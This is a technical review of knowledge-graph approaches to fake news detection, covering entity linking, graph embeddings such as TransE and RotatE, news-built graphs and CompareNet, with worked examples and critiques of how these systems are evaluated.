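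High scores on AIDA don't reliably predict performance on political or medical news. Bast and colleagues found that 44% of AIDA's articles are about sport, where "France" usually means a team, and a linker can learn this pattern from the training articles. The scores of 73% to 78% are more realistic for a detector that has to find its own mentions, and they mean that roughly one link in four is wrong or missing.

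### Wrong, missing and outdated entries

A linker often chooses the wrong entity when a name has one dominant meaning and the writer intends another. In several of AIDA's match reports, "England" means the national football team. Polat and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini kept choosing the country, even though the team was among its candidates and the text described a match. It also linked "Asian Cup" to the tournament in general when the article was about the 1996 edition.

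Such errors are common when a place name stands for something other than the place. Bast and colleagues measured error rates of 27% to 31% on these mentions for REL, GENRE and ReFinED, and 63% for TAGME. TAGME also tends to link nationalities to languages, such as "Polish" in "Polish citizens" to the Polish language. If a detector averages entity vectors, linking errors have a larger effect in short texts, because one wrong link in a headline with two entities contributes half of the average.

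Sometimes the right entity is missing from the knowledge graph. In News-Fair, 18% of mentions had no match in Wikidata. A linker that always returns an entity will link these mentions to the wrong one, and REL often did.

Language models can decline to choose an entity, but they do so unreliably. When the right entity was absent from the BM25 candidates, GPT-5.4-mini declined in only 45% of cases on average. Haffoudhi and colleagues ran a harder test on job skills, where 813 of 1,824 phrases had no entry in the database. LELA recognised that the entry was missing for between 5% and 39% of these phrases, depending on the language model and the search method.

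An entity may also have an entry that predates the event in the news. The original TAGME used a Wikipedia snapshot from November 2009, when Maradona was Argentina's coach, so his page there doesn't mention that he left the job the following year.

Age affects entity linking as well as the facts in the graph. *TempEL* (2023) introduced a dataset of yearly Wikipedia snapshots from 2013 to 2022. Over time, linking accuracy fell by up to 3.1% for entities present in every snapshot and by up to 17.9% for new entities. *Neural Approaches to Entity-Centric Information Extraction* (2023), which describes the same experiments, attributes the decline mainly to the growing number of increasingly specific candidates. It adds that a model can link a new entity correctly only if its pretraining data included the relevant facts.

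A newer snapshot is not always better, though, and the snapshot seems to work best when it matches the age of the text. Bast and colleagues compared versions of REL with Wikipedia from 2014 and 2019, and the older version did better on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was the set of Wikipedia passages from 2020.

### Wikidata and Wikidata5M

As of 2025, Wikidata had more than 100 million entities, 12,000 kinds of relation and 10 billion triples, according to Zhou and colleagues. In 2021, the OGB project, which publishes datasets for machine learning on graphs, extracted 91 million entities but only 601 million triples from it. The smaller triple count covers links between entities, while the larger one presumably also includes names, dates and other values, which probably explains most of the difference.

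Researchers rarely train embeddings on all of Wikidata. Mayank and colleagues, like Koloski and colleagues, use Wikidata5M, a subset that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) built for *KEPLER*, a language model trained partly on a knowledge graph. Wikidata5M is based on the July 2019 version of Wikidata and includes an entity only if it has a Wikipedia page whose opening section is at least five words long. A triple is included if both of its entities were kept and its relation has a page in Wikidata.

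The result has 4,594,485 entities, 822 relations and 20,624,575 triples. Each triple involves two entities, so an entity appears in about nine triples on average. A third of the entities are people, and another 8% are species and other biological groups.

Wikidata5M contains less than 5% of today's Wikidata entities. The missing ones are mostly obscure, since they had no usable Wikipedia page, but the graph's July 2019 date is a serious limitation for news. It predates both COVID-19 and Joe Biden's presidency. A linker that searches current Wikidata can find the right entry for COVID-19 but have no vector to fetch, which matters for any detector that uses this graph on COVID-19 posts.

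### Vectors from triples

Most entity embeddings come from triples alone. An embedding method assigns a vector to each entity and relation and uses a formula to score how plausible a triple is. It then creates false triples by replacing the head or tail of a real one with a random entity. Training adjusts the vectors until the real triples score better than the false ones.

The simplest of these methods is TransE, from 2013. It treats a relation as a step from one entity to another, so that h + r ≈ t for a true triple (h, r, t). The distance ‖h + r − t‖ measures how far a triple is from satisfying h + r = t exactly.

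Suppose the vector for Rome is (1, 2) and the vector for "is the capital of" is (2, 1). Their sum is (3, 3), so the country whose capital is Rome should be near that point. Each distance below is the difference in the first coordinate plus the difference in the second.

| Tail entity | Vector | Distance from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy (true) | (3.5, 3) | 0.5 |
| France (false) | (3, 4) | 1 |
| India (false) | (5, 1) | 4 |

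TransE's loss function requires a false triple to be further off than the true one by at least a margin γ:

loss = max(0, γ + d_true − d_false)

With a margin of 1, the loss for India is max(0, 1 + 0.5 − 4) = 0, so training changes nothing. For France it is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so training moves Italy closer to (3, 3) and France farther from it.

Later work often uses a smoother loss, and Wang and colleagues train KEPLER with this one:

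loss = −log s(γ − d_true) − (1/n) Σ log s(d_false − γ)

The function s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over n false triples. This version compares each distance with the margin instead of comparing the distances with each other.

Treating relations as steps works well for some relations and badly for others. TransE can represent antisymmetric relations, which never hold in both directions. For example, the step for "is the capital of" leads from Rome to Italy but not from Italy to Rome. TransE can also represent inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of", by reversing the step, and compose relations by adding steps. *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (2021) gives the example that my sister's daughter is my niece.

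Marriage, however, is symmetric. If h + r = t and t + r = h, then 2r = 0, so r must be zero and the two spouses must have the same vector. A similar problem arises when many entities have the same relation to a single entity. If thousands of people were born in Rome, then h + r = t would put them all at the same point. In practice, the trained vectors satisfy many triples only approximately.

DistMult scores a triple by multiplying the three vectors position by position and adding up the products:

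score = Σ_k h_k r_k t_k

DistMult gives (Rome, is the capital of, Italy) and (Italy, is the capital of, Rome) the same score because the order of multiplication makes no difference. It therefore suits symmetric relations such as marriage but cannot represent the direction of any relation.

ComplEx corrects this by using complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of i, where i² = −1):

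score = real part of Σ_k h_k r_k t̄_k

The bar over t stands for the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part. For example, if each vector is a single number, with Rome = 1, Italy = i and "is the capital of" = i, the true triple scores 1 × i × (−i) = 1, while the reversed one scores i × i × 1 = −1. If the relation is a real number, both directions score the same, so ComplEx can also represent symmetric relations such as marriage. Mayank and colleagues chose ComplEx because it handles antisymmetric relations.

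*RotatE* (2019) also uses complex numbers but treats a relation as a rotation. Each number in the relation's vector has length 1, so multiplying by it rotates the corresponding number in h by an angle, and the result should equal t. A half-turn can represent a symmetric relation, since repeating it leads back to the start. Rotating the other way gives the inverse relation, and composing two relations adds their angles.

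RotatE adds angles and TransE adds vectors to combine relations, so both give the same result in either order. This causes errors when the order matters. A person's father's wife is usually their mother, while their wife's father is their father-in-law, but both methods would treat these as the same relation.

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on Wikidata5M. They hid one entity of a known triple and had each method rank all the entities in the graph as possible answers. The last two columns show how often the hidden entity ranked first and how often in the top ten.

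| Method | Symmetric | Antisymmetric | Inverse | Composed | Ranked first | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17.0% | 39.2% |
| DistMult | Yes | No | No | No | 20.8% | 33.4% |
| ComplEx | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 22.8% | 37.3% |
| RotatE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.4% | 39.0% |

(Koloski and colleagues list composition among TransE's abilities in one table and leave it out in another. The formula settles the matter, since the sum of two steps is also a step.)

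RotatE can represent all four patterns, but it ranks the right entity first only slightly more often than ComplEx does, and TransE places the right entity in the top ten marginally more often than RotatE. The choice of method should therefore matter less for a news classifier than the table of patterns suggests. A classifier uses only the entity vectors and does not predict the tail of a triple.

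### Vectors from descriptions

These methods store one vector per entity, so an entity absent from training has none. Adding it properly means retraining, which Kochsiek (2023), in *Wikidata5M-SI*, calls infeasible for large graphs. This is a particular drawback for news, which often concerns newly notable people and events.

The alternative is to compute the vector from a text description. KEPLER feeds the opening section of an entity's Wikipedia page, up to 512 tokens, into a pretrained language model and uses the output at a special start marker as the entity's vector. Training on triples uses TransE's distance with the smoother loss given above, and it updates the language model itself instead of a table of stored vectors. The model also continues training to predict hidden words in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found that it did poorly on language tasks without this additional training.

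A model trained this way can produce a vector for any entity that has a description, even if the description is new. The same network also processes the article, whereas embeddings trained separately on triples don't naturally correspond to text vectors. A detector that combines those embeddings with text vectors has to learn how the two relate from its labelled articles, and it may have only a few hundred.

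Descriptions can also contain too little information. A new entity may have only a sentence or two, and the opening of a long page leaves out most of what is known about its subject. CompareNet combines descriptions with triples.

### What information does an entity vector hold?

Entities with similar relations to similar neighbours tend to get similar vectors. The vector for one US senator is likely to be close to those of other senators, and far from those of films or diseases. This can help a classifier with names that never appeared in its training articles, because it can apply what it learned from stories about one senator to another with a similar vector.

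However, an entity's vector contains no information about the article. Mayank and colleagues' example headline yields one vector for Trump and one for Russia. "US Officials See Link Between Trump and Russia" makes the opposite claim but yields the same two vectors and the same average, so any difference in the classifier's output must come from the text.

In principle, a detector could use the embedding method's formula to score a claim as a triple. But the claim would have to fit one of Wikidata5M's 822 relations, and few news events fit neatly into a relation such as "born in" or "member of". Even when a claim fits, the score measures how closely it resembles the triples in the graph. In the TransE example, "Rome is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of India" are both false, but the first scores much better.

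The ranking test also shows how imprecise these scores are for facts that belong in the graph. RotatE ranked the right entity first less than a quarter of the time, even though the test facts were of the same kind as its training facts. A true report of an unexpected event is harder still to score, because the event is not in the graph and resembles little that is. A low score for such a report would reflect its novelty, and many false reports are novel too.

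## How is one graph built across many news articles?

The entity vectors described so far come from external graphs, which are weakest on recent events. Pan, Pavlova and colleagues (2018), in *Content Based Fake News Detection Using Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of the triple (Anthony Weiner, cooperate with, FBI), from an article on the 2016 US election. DBpedia, which is extracted from Wikipedia, has entries for both but no "cooperate with" relation. Wu, Yuan and Ning (2021), in *Incorporating Relational Knowledge in Explainable Fake News Detection*, add that keeping an external graph current takes a lot of human labour, and that much of its content is noise for fake news detection.

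A news-built graph pools triples from many articles, so articles that mention the same entity share a node. The graph shows which entities and relations tend to appear in fake articles and which in true ones. A detector cannot use a graph made from fake news to look up facts, because some of its triples are false.

### Separate graphs for fake and true news

Pan and colleagues took 1,400 fake articles on the election from a Kaggle dataset. They also collected 1,400 articles from the BBC, Sky News and The Independent, and treated these as true without checking each one. They built graphs from 1,000 articles of each kind and kept 400 of each for testing.

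Pan and colleagues ran OpenIE, a program that extracts triples without a fixed list of relations, on only the title and first two sentences of each article. They then cleaned up the output, for example by shortening the entity "western mainstream media like John Kerry" to "western mainstream media". The fake articles yielded about 8,000 triples and the true ones 19,000. A third graph, from DBpedia, combined 312,000 triples within four steps of the entry on the election with 760,000 about entities in the fake articles.

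Pan and colleagues trained a TransE model on each graph. To classify a new article, they extract its triples and compute a "bias" for each one, which is the squared distance by which it misses TransE's target:

b(h, r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖²

A triple with a high bias fits the graph poorly. The article's score is the average or the maximum bias over its triples. A version called B-TransE computes this score with a model of true news and a model of fake news, then assigns the article the label of the model with the lower score. The two ways of scoring can disagree, as in this invented example.

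| Triple | Bias under true-news model | Bias under fake-news model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Third | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Using the average makes a "true" label more likely, while using the maximum makes "fake" more likely. Pan and colleagues prefer the maximum because many triples in a fake article may be true. B-TransE also assumes that distances in the two models are on the same scale, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

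The F1 scores on the 800 test articles were as follows.

| Graphs used | Maximum bias | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| True news | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| DBpedia | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Fake news and true news | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Fake news and DBpedia | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Labelling every article fake would give an F1 of 0.67. Pan and colleagues conclude that two models are better than one, but with maximum bias the pair of news-built graphs did no better than either graph alone. The clear gain came from pairing the fake-news graph with DBpedia. Even that result is uncertain, because they selected DBpedia triples using entities from the fake articles and do not say that they excluded the test articles. If they included the test articles, the graph covered entities in the fake ones better than entities in the true ones.

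Pan and colleagues also trained a support vector machine on the vector h + r − t for the triple with the highest bias. It reached its best accuracy, 0.89, when it used the fake-news graph and DBpedia together. This figure is inconsistent with the reported precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.88, which imply an accuracy of about 0.85 on a balanced test set. In two other versions of the classifier, adding the fake-news graph to DBpedia raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

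### One graph for both kinds of news

Wu and colleagues put fake and true articles into a single graph and combine it with the text. Their example uses two items about Hillary Clinton. In the fake one, 11 tons of steel and iron jump the rails and kill Clinton as she sits with her daughter Chelsea at the Chappaqua Motor Speedway, which does not exist. In the true one, she delivers remarks at the National Urban League conference. Both items add triples to the same Clinton node, such as (steel and iron, kill, Hillary Clinton) and (Hillary Clinton, deliver, remarks).

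OpenIE makes many mistakes on news. For example, it extracted the triple (american people, must, must able) from a sentence that begins "the American people must be able to trust". Wu and colleagues clean up the triples in three ways.

1. A coreference program replaces pronouns with the entities they refer to. (The same sentence goes on to mention "the American people government", probably because the program replaced "their".)
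2. A lemmatiser reduces each verb to its base form, so that "delivers" and "delivered" become the same relation. The program keeps only this verb and drops any adverbs.
3. A filter removes every entity that does not contain a noun, such as "must able".

The second step reduces duplicate relations, but as described it would also drop the word "not", so "did not approve" and "approved" would become the same relation.

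### How CompGCN and ConvE learn the vectors

A plain GCN ignores the names of relations. Wu and colleagues use a compositional graph convolutional network (CompGCN), which gives each relation its own vector and combines it with the subject's vector before passing it on:

h′_v = f( Σ_(u,r) W φ(h_u, o_r) )

The sum runs over the edges that point to entity v. For each edge, h_u is the vector of the subject and o_r is the vector of the relation. The function φ combines these two vectors, W is a matrix of learned weights, and f is a non-linear function. Each layer also updates the relation vectors by multiplying them by another learned matrix.

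For φ, Wu and colleagues use circular correlation. It multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products, then shifts the second vector by one place and repeats:

φ(a, b)_k = Σ_i a_i b_(i+k)

Positions past the end wrap around to the start. If Clinton's vector is (1, 2, 0), "sit with" is (0, 1, 3) and "deliver" is (1, 0, 0), Clinton's node contributes (2, 7, 3) to Chelsea's node and (1, 0, 2) to the node for "remarks". In a plain GCN, both nodes would receive a multiple of (1, 2, 0).

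The vectors need a training task, and Wu and colleagues use link prediction with a method called ConvE. Given "Hillary Clinton" and "deliver", the network has to predict "remarks". ConvE passes the vectors of the subject and relation through a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the numbers, and then through several ordinary layers. The output is a predicted vector for the object. A score q measures how similar this is to the vector of a candidate entity, and training minimises

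loss = −Σ [ y log s(q) + (1 − y) log(1 − s(q)) ]

Here y is 1 for the right object and 0 for a randomly chosen one, and s is the function from the previous section that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This stage doesn't use the labels "fake" and "true". The vectors reflect which entities appear together and in which relations, and the classifier later learns how these patterns relate to the labels.

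### From entity vectors to a label

The text goes through a separate network. For each article, Wu and colleagues build a graph of its words and weight the edges by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words share a sentence than chance would predict:

PMI(i, j) = log( N n_ij / (n_i n_j) )

N is the number of sentences in the article, n_i and n_j are the numbers of sentences containing each word, and n_ij is the number containing both. In an article of 20 sentences, two words that each appear in four sentences, and appear together in three, have a PMI of log 3.75, or about 1.32. If each appears in ten sentences and they appear together in five, the PMI is zero, and the program adds no edge. One GCN layer updates the word vectors, and averaging them gives a document vector d.

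The document vector then determines how much each entity counts. The network converts each entity vector h_i into a vector t_i of the same length as d and computes

α_i = exp(t_i · d) / Σ_k exp(t_k · d)

The article's knowledge vector is Σ_i α_i h_i. A final layer takes this vector concatenated with d and outputs the probability that the article is fake.

This last stage does not use relation vectors. Wu and colleagues motivate their method with the triples (Obama, approves, nuclear deals), which is fake, and (Obama, plans, nuclear policy changes), which is real. Their classifier can tell these apart because the objects differ. If only the verb changed, the entity vectors would be the same, and the classifier would have to rely on the text.

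### Results with and without the entity vectors

Wu and colleagues tested their detector, KGF, on balanced test sets with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the articles serves once as the test set. They used 843 articles from PolitiFact, 1,000 from GossipCop and 500 from Celebrity, a collection of true and false celebrity stories. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Celebrity | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
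|---|---|---|---|
| Entity vectors only (CompGCN) | 51.8 | 63.6 | 61.1 |
| Text CNN | 64.4 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| Text CNN + entity vectors | 68.4 | 81.6 | 71.2 |
| Text GCN | 62.0 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Text GCN + entity vectors (KGF) | 71.4 | 86.0 | 73.3 |

Adding entity vectors helped in all six comparisons. The gain was 6 to 9 points for the GCN but only 1 to 4 for the CNN, which is less than the reported spread of the CNN version's scores on Celebrity (8.3 points) and GossipCop (6.0). The graph features alone scored close to chance on Celebrity, where KGF shows its largest gain over the text GCN. They may be useful only in combination with the text, or the larger network may fit the data better. The paper does not include a run with untrained entity vectors, which could have separated these explanations. It also does not include a pretrained language model such as BERT among the baselines.

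To explain a verdict, KGF lists the entities and relations with the highest attention weights. For a fake story about police finding a meth lab run by employees at an Alabama Walmart, these included "meth lab", "Police" and the back room of the store. These items summarise the story well but give no reason to doubt it. Wu and colleagues note that the highlighted triples can be true or false.

### Each article as part of a larger graph

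Han, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection*, first built a separate graph for each article and classified each graph. Accuracy averaged only about 73%, which they attribute to the small number of triples in a typical article. They then merged the triples from all articles into one graph and treated each article as the subgraph made up of its own triples. Subgraphs can overlap when articles mention the same entities.

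Han and colleagues also replaced the standard relation extractors, which assign relations from a fixed list of 41 to 96 and often return "no relation" for news sentences. Their program uses a grammar parser to find each verb's subject and its objects or complements, then makes a triple from every pair. "David Warner trolls Virat Kohli on Instagram over his grey beard" becomes (David Warner, troll, Virat Kohli), which leaves out Instagram and the beard. If the verb is negated, its label gets the prefix "not_". This method produced more than ten times as many triples as the standard extractors.

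To classify the subgraphs, Han and colleagues use SubGNN, a network that can take in three kinds of information: where a subgraph lies in the larger graph, which nodes are in and around it, and how those nodes are connected. Connection patterns alone worked best. SubGNN samples small pieces of the graph, called anchor patches, and updates the vector h of each connected part of an article's subgraph according to its similarity to them:

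h′ = σ( M [ h ‖ Σ_i γ_i a_i ] )

Here a_i is the vector of the i-th patch, γ_i is its similarity to the part of the subgraph, and M holds learned weights. The formula has no term for the verb on an edge, so "care" and "not_care" would give the same result if they joined the same nodes. The network could instead be relying on the number of triples, which grows with article length, or on how many of the article's entities appear in other articles. Han and colleagues do not test these possibilities.

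They trained this model alongside a text model and a model of how each item spread on Twitter. They also ran Pan and colleagues' method on the same articles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, maximum bias | 66.2 | 72.3 |
| Pan and colleagues, average bias | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| Subgraph | 83.7 | 78.3 |
| Text | 82.9 | 78.8 |
| Subgraph + text | 85.8 | 80.0 |
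| Spread on Twitter | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Twitter + text | 88.4 | 86.1 |
| All three | 91.9 | 87.1 |

Average bias worked better than maximum bias here, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues found. The subgraph model did about as well as the text model, although it uses far less of the article. Adding the subgraph model to the text model raised accuracy by 2.9 points on PolitiFact, but that is only about two of the roughly 62 test articles. On GossipCop the gain was 1.2 points, or about 13 of 1,100 articles, which is about one standard error.

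### Joining articles to a medical graph

An external graph can also connect articles to one another. *DETERRENT* (Cui, Seo and colleagues, 2020) adds health articles as nodes to KnowLife, a graph of 25,334 medical entity names and 591,171 triples extracted from research papers and health websites. Each article has an edge to every medical entity it mentions. Two articles that mention the same drug are therefore two edges apart, and an article on diabetes is close to facts about the disease's causes and treatments.

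Cui and colleagues use six positive relations from KnowLife, such as Heals and Causes, and four negative ones, such as DoesNotHeal, and model the two kinds separately. They illustrate the need for negative relations with two drugs, calcitriol and Actonel. Both treat calcium deficiency, and calcitriol also relieves hypocalcaemia (low calcium in the blood). A graph network would tend to give the drugs similar vectors, which would wrongly imply that Actonel relieves hypocalcaemia too, but the graph contains a triple recording that it does not.

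DETERRENT scores a pair of entities by multiplying their vectors through a matrix for the relation, and adds a loss that compares a positive triple with a negative one:

loss = −log s(m_positive − m_negative)

The loss is 0.20 if the positive triple scores 2 and the negative one 0.5, and 1.70 if the scores are reversed. Training therefore moves calcitriol towards hypocalcaemia and Actonel away from it.

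The graph affects the verdict indirectly. A recurrent network processes the article's words in both directions and weights each word by comparing it with a guide vector g. DETERRENT replaces g with a mixture,

g′ = γg + (1 − γ) W h

where h is the vector of the article's node in the graph, W is a learned matrix and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The graph thus changes which words count most, and the final layer sees only the weighted words.

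Cui and colleagues tested this on 2,269 diabetes articles and 6,099 cancer articles, about a quarter of them misinformation. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | Diabetes | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| DETERRENT | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| Without the loss for negative relations | 81.5 | 91.0 |
| Node vector joined to the text vector instead of guiding it | 79.7 | 84.3 |
| Plain graph network without relations | 75.5 | 77.0 |
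| Best competing detector | 80.0 | 80.3 |

Removing negative relations lowered DETERRENT's scores by two to three points. Removing all relations lowered them much more, but that version also used a different graph network, so the missing relations may not explain the whole drop. Cui and colleagues omitted the scores of the text network alone, describing them as "far from satisfactory", so readers cannot tell from the table how much the medical graph contributes in total. The factual articles come from seven outlets, including the Mayo Clinic and WebMD, while the misinformation comes from items collected through Snopes and a tool called Hoaxy, so a classifier could partly be recognising the outlets.

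The medical triples are noisy too. Cui and colleagues print source sentences for KnowLife. According to one, a corticosteroid may raise blood sugar, especially in people with severe diabetes, but the resulting triple is (Corticosteroid, Causes, Diabetes). Another is about the risks of anaemia for patients who already have diabetes, but its triple is (Anemia, CreatesRiskFor, Diabetes).

Even accurate triples can be poor evidence about an article. In one example, a misinformation article reports a correlation between sugary drinks and several cancers, including liver cancer. Cui and colleagues treat the lack of a direct edge from sugar to liver cancer in the graph as evidence against the article. But the graph has edges from sugar to fatty liver disease and from liver diseases to liver cancer, and they argue elsewhere that such paths make an article more credible. In another example, DETERRENT's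 explanation for a "misinformation" verdict is the triple (Insulin, DoesNotHeal, Diabetes). The triple is correct in the sense that insulin is not a cure, but accurate articles about insulin treatment would link to it too.

### Adding only news judged to be true

A more recent system, DYNAMO, checks each news item before adding triples from it, to keep false triples out of the graph. *A Dynamic Knowledge Update-Driven Model with Large Language Models for Fake News* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. DYNAMO starts from a graph that a language model extracts from reliable texts. To check an item, it divides the item into sub-questions and answers each one with the help of the five most relevant triples. It repeats this with several different divisions and takes the majority verdict. If the verdict is "true", it extracts new triples from the item and from its own reasoning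 and adds them to the graph.

In one case, DYNAMO inferred from two wartime posts that Dwight Eisenhower had been Kenneth Anderson's superior, and stored this as a triple. It then used the triple to confirm a second claim about the two men, which it would otherwise have classified as fake.

The graph raised the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small language model, only slightly, from 60.1% to 62.5% on the Hover dataset and from 60.4% to 61.7% on Feverous. Updating the graph along the way added about one point on average. Both datasets consist of claims based on Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't test breaking news. DYNAMO's precision on true items was about 74%, so roughly one in four items it accepted was false. Triples from these false items also enter the graph, where they can lead to later mistakes.

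### When an entity carries a label to new articles

Wu and colleagues regard the link between Hillary Clinton and "steel and iron" as untrustworthy because the two appear together only in fake news. Their classifier can use such a pattern even though the entity vectors contain no labels. Suppose the speedway appeared only in fake training articles, while Clinton appeared in both kinds. The final layer may then learn weights that make the speedway's vector contribute +3 towards "fake" and Clinton's contribute 0. If a new article mentions both, the model gives them equal attention, and the text contributes −0.5, the total is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 = 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability that the article is fake. Without the speedway, the probability would be 38%.

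Whether this is evidence depends on why the entity appeared only in fake articles. A place that doesn't exist is a good reason to distrust any news report set there, whatever event it describes. An invented expert or a sham cure can also be a reason for distrust. But an article debunking the hoax would mention the same speedway and receive the same +3.

In a small training sample, steel and iron may appear only in fake articles by chance. A classifier that learns this association would then treat a true report about steel tariffs as suspicious. The same can happen with a real person who is a frequent target of hoaxes.

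Memorisation can also raise test scores. If two websites carry the speedway story and a random split puts one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can label the second copy correctly by recognising the entity, even if it cannot judge new stories. Keeping all articles about one event on the same side of the split would prevent this, but none of the four experiments on whole articles reports doing so.

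### Test articles inside the graph

Another problem is that a pooled graph may already include the articles used to test the detector. The four studies differ on this point.

| Study | Did the graph include the test articles? |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Not the news-built graphs; the selection of DBpedia triples is unclear |
| Wu and colleagues | Unclear. They write that the triples come from training data, but give a single count of triples for all articles |
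| Han and colleagues | Yes, without their labels |
| Cui and colleagues | Apparently yes, without their labels |

Including unlabelled articles is a legitimate research design, but it differs from real use, where the next article does not yet exist during training. *Meta-Path-based Fake News Detection Leveraging Multi-level Social Context Information* (2021) explains that an inductive method, unlike a transductive one, can compute a vector for a node that first appears at test time.

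TransE is transductive, so it has no embeddings for entities missing from its training data, and Pan and colleagues do not explain how they handle triples with entities that first appear in a test article. *Investigating Content-based Fake News Detection using Knowledge Graphs* (Germishuys, 2019) reports an F-score of 0.74 for similar models trained on news about the same election, but this score covers only entities and relations that were in the training data.

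New entities are common in news-built graphs. Wu and colleagues' PolitiFact graph has 51,918 entities from 843 articles. Each entity appears in about 3.5 triples on average, so many probably occur in only one article. If the graph really excluded the test articles, many entities in those articles would have had no vector. Wu and colleagues write that their network can infer vectors for new entities, but they do not describe this step in the experiment.

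The best measurement of the effect comes from social graphs. *Revisiting Fake News Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested four detectors that use data about who shared each article. These detectors normally build one fixed graph from the whole dataset, including posts written after the training period. When Kim and colleagues restricted training to articles and posts from before a cut-off date, F1 fell by up to 8.6 points on PolitiFact and GossipCop. Part of the drop may come from changes in the news itself, since all the test articles were now newer than the training articles. *An Interactive Framework for Profiling News Media Sources* (2023) uses a stricter test in which no test node is connected to a training node, and an established graph model struggled there too.

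For graphs built from news, the closest experiment is by Han and colleagues, who trained on the earliest 70% of GossipCop items and measured performance on the rest week by week. The subgraph and text models declined noticeably in the first few weeks, more than the models using Twitter data, then stayed fairly stable until week 25. Han and colleagues do not say whether they rebuilt the graph without the later articles, so the subgraph model may still have had an advantage it would lack in real use.

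## How can an article be compared with what a knowledge base says?

An entity's vector from an external graph is the same in every article. CompareNet, the detector from the mammogram example, compares this vector with a second one computed from the article. Hu and colleagues assume that the two vectors match more closely in trusted articles than in fake ones.

### Sentences, topics and entities in one graph

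CompareNet builds a graph for each article. An LSTM turns each sentence into a vector of 100 numbers, and an edge connects each pair of sentences, as in the sentence graph of Vaibhav and colleagues.

The topic nodes come from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Hu and colleagues ran LDA on all the sentences in the dataset, with the number of topics set to 100. They connected each sentence by two-way edges to its two most probable topics, after trying one to five topics per sentence and finding that two worked best on the validation articles. They added topics because health articles are more often fake and economy articles are more often trusted. This correlation helps prediction, but it isn't evidence that a particular health article is false.

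TAGME supplies the entity nodes. A one-way edge runs from each sentence to every entity it mentions. Each entity node starts with its vector from Wikipedia, so a two-way edge would mix accurate information about the entity into the sentence vectors. Hu and colleagues expected this to cause classification errors, presumably because a false sentence would then look more like a true one.

### Attention to types and to nodes

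A single graph layer updates all the vectors:

H′ = σ( Σ_τ B_τ H_τ W_τ )

The sum runs over the three types of node. H_τ holds the vectors of the nodes of type τ, and W_τ converts them to a common length of 32 numbers. B_τ holds attention weights, which the network computes at two levels:

α_τ = softmax over types of σ( μ_τᵀ [h_v ‖ h_τ] )

β_vu = softmax over neighbours of σ( νᵀ α_τ [h_v ‖ h_u] )

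The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, as in a GAT. The vector h_τ is a weighted sum of node v's neighbours of type τ, and α_τ measures how relevant that type is to v. The weight β_vu then measures how much the individual neighbour u counts. The vectors μ_τ and ν are learned.

The type weight multiplies a neighbour's score before the softmax, so a neighbour of the more relevant type can get less attention when scores are negative. Suppose a sentence has two neighbours, another sentence with a type weight of 0.75 and a topic with a type weight of 0.25. If both neighbours have a raw score of 2, the scaled scores are 1.5 and 0.5, and the attention weights are 0.73 for the neighbouring sentence and 0.27 for the topic. If both raw scores are −2, the scaled scores after LeakyReLU are −0.3 and −0.1, and the topic gets the larger attention weight, 0.55, despite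 its lower type weight.

With only one layer, an entity node receives information only from the sentences that mention it. Two entities that appear together in one sentence and nowhere else therefore receive the same information, and their nodes differ only if they keep part of their starting vectors. They probably do, since the formula for h_τ includes self-edges, but then the vector meant to represent the article already contains some of the Wikipedia vector it will be compared with.

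### Two sources for the Wikipedia vector

CompareNet computes the Wikipedia vector from two others. One is a TransE embedding, e_s, learned from the entity's triples. The other, e_d, is the output of an LSTM that processes the first paragraph of the entity's Wikipedia page. A gate g mixes them position by position:

e_KB = g ⊙ e_s + (1 − g) ⊙ e_d

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position. Each number in g lies between 0 and 1, so the mix can weight the triples more heavily in one position and the description more heavily in another. Training sets the gate along with the other weights. Hu and colleagues describe the gate as specific to the entity. If so, an entity that first appears in a test article has an untrained gate.

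### The comparison, step by step

Let x be the entity's vector from the article and y its Wikipedia vector, which a learned matrix has converted to the same length. The comparison vector is

a = W_a [ x − y ‖ x ⊙ y ]

The difference is meant to show how close the vectors are, and the product is meant to show how relevant they are to each other. W_a is another learned matrix that reduces the 64 numbers in the brackets to 32.

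The table shows the calculation for one entity, using vectors of two numbers. The conversion matrix leaves y unchanged. W_a adds the first difference to the first product and subtracts the second product from the second difference.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from triples | given | (1, 4) |
| Vector from description | given | (3, 0) |
| Gate | given | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Wikipedia vector y | (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0) | (2, 1) |
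| Article vector x | given | (1, 3) |
| Difference x − y | (1 − 2, 3 − 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Product x ⊙ y | (1 × 2, 3 × 1) | (2, 3) |
| Comparison vector a | (−1 + 2, 2 − 3) | (1, −1) |

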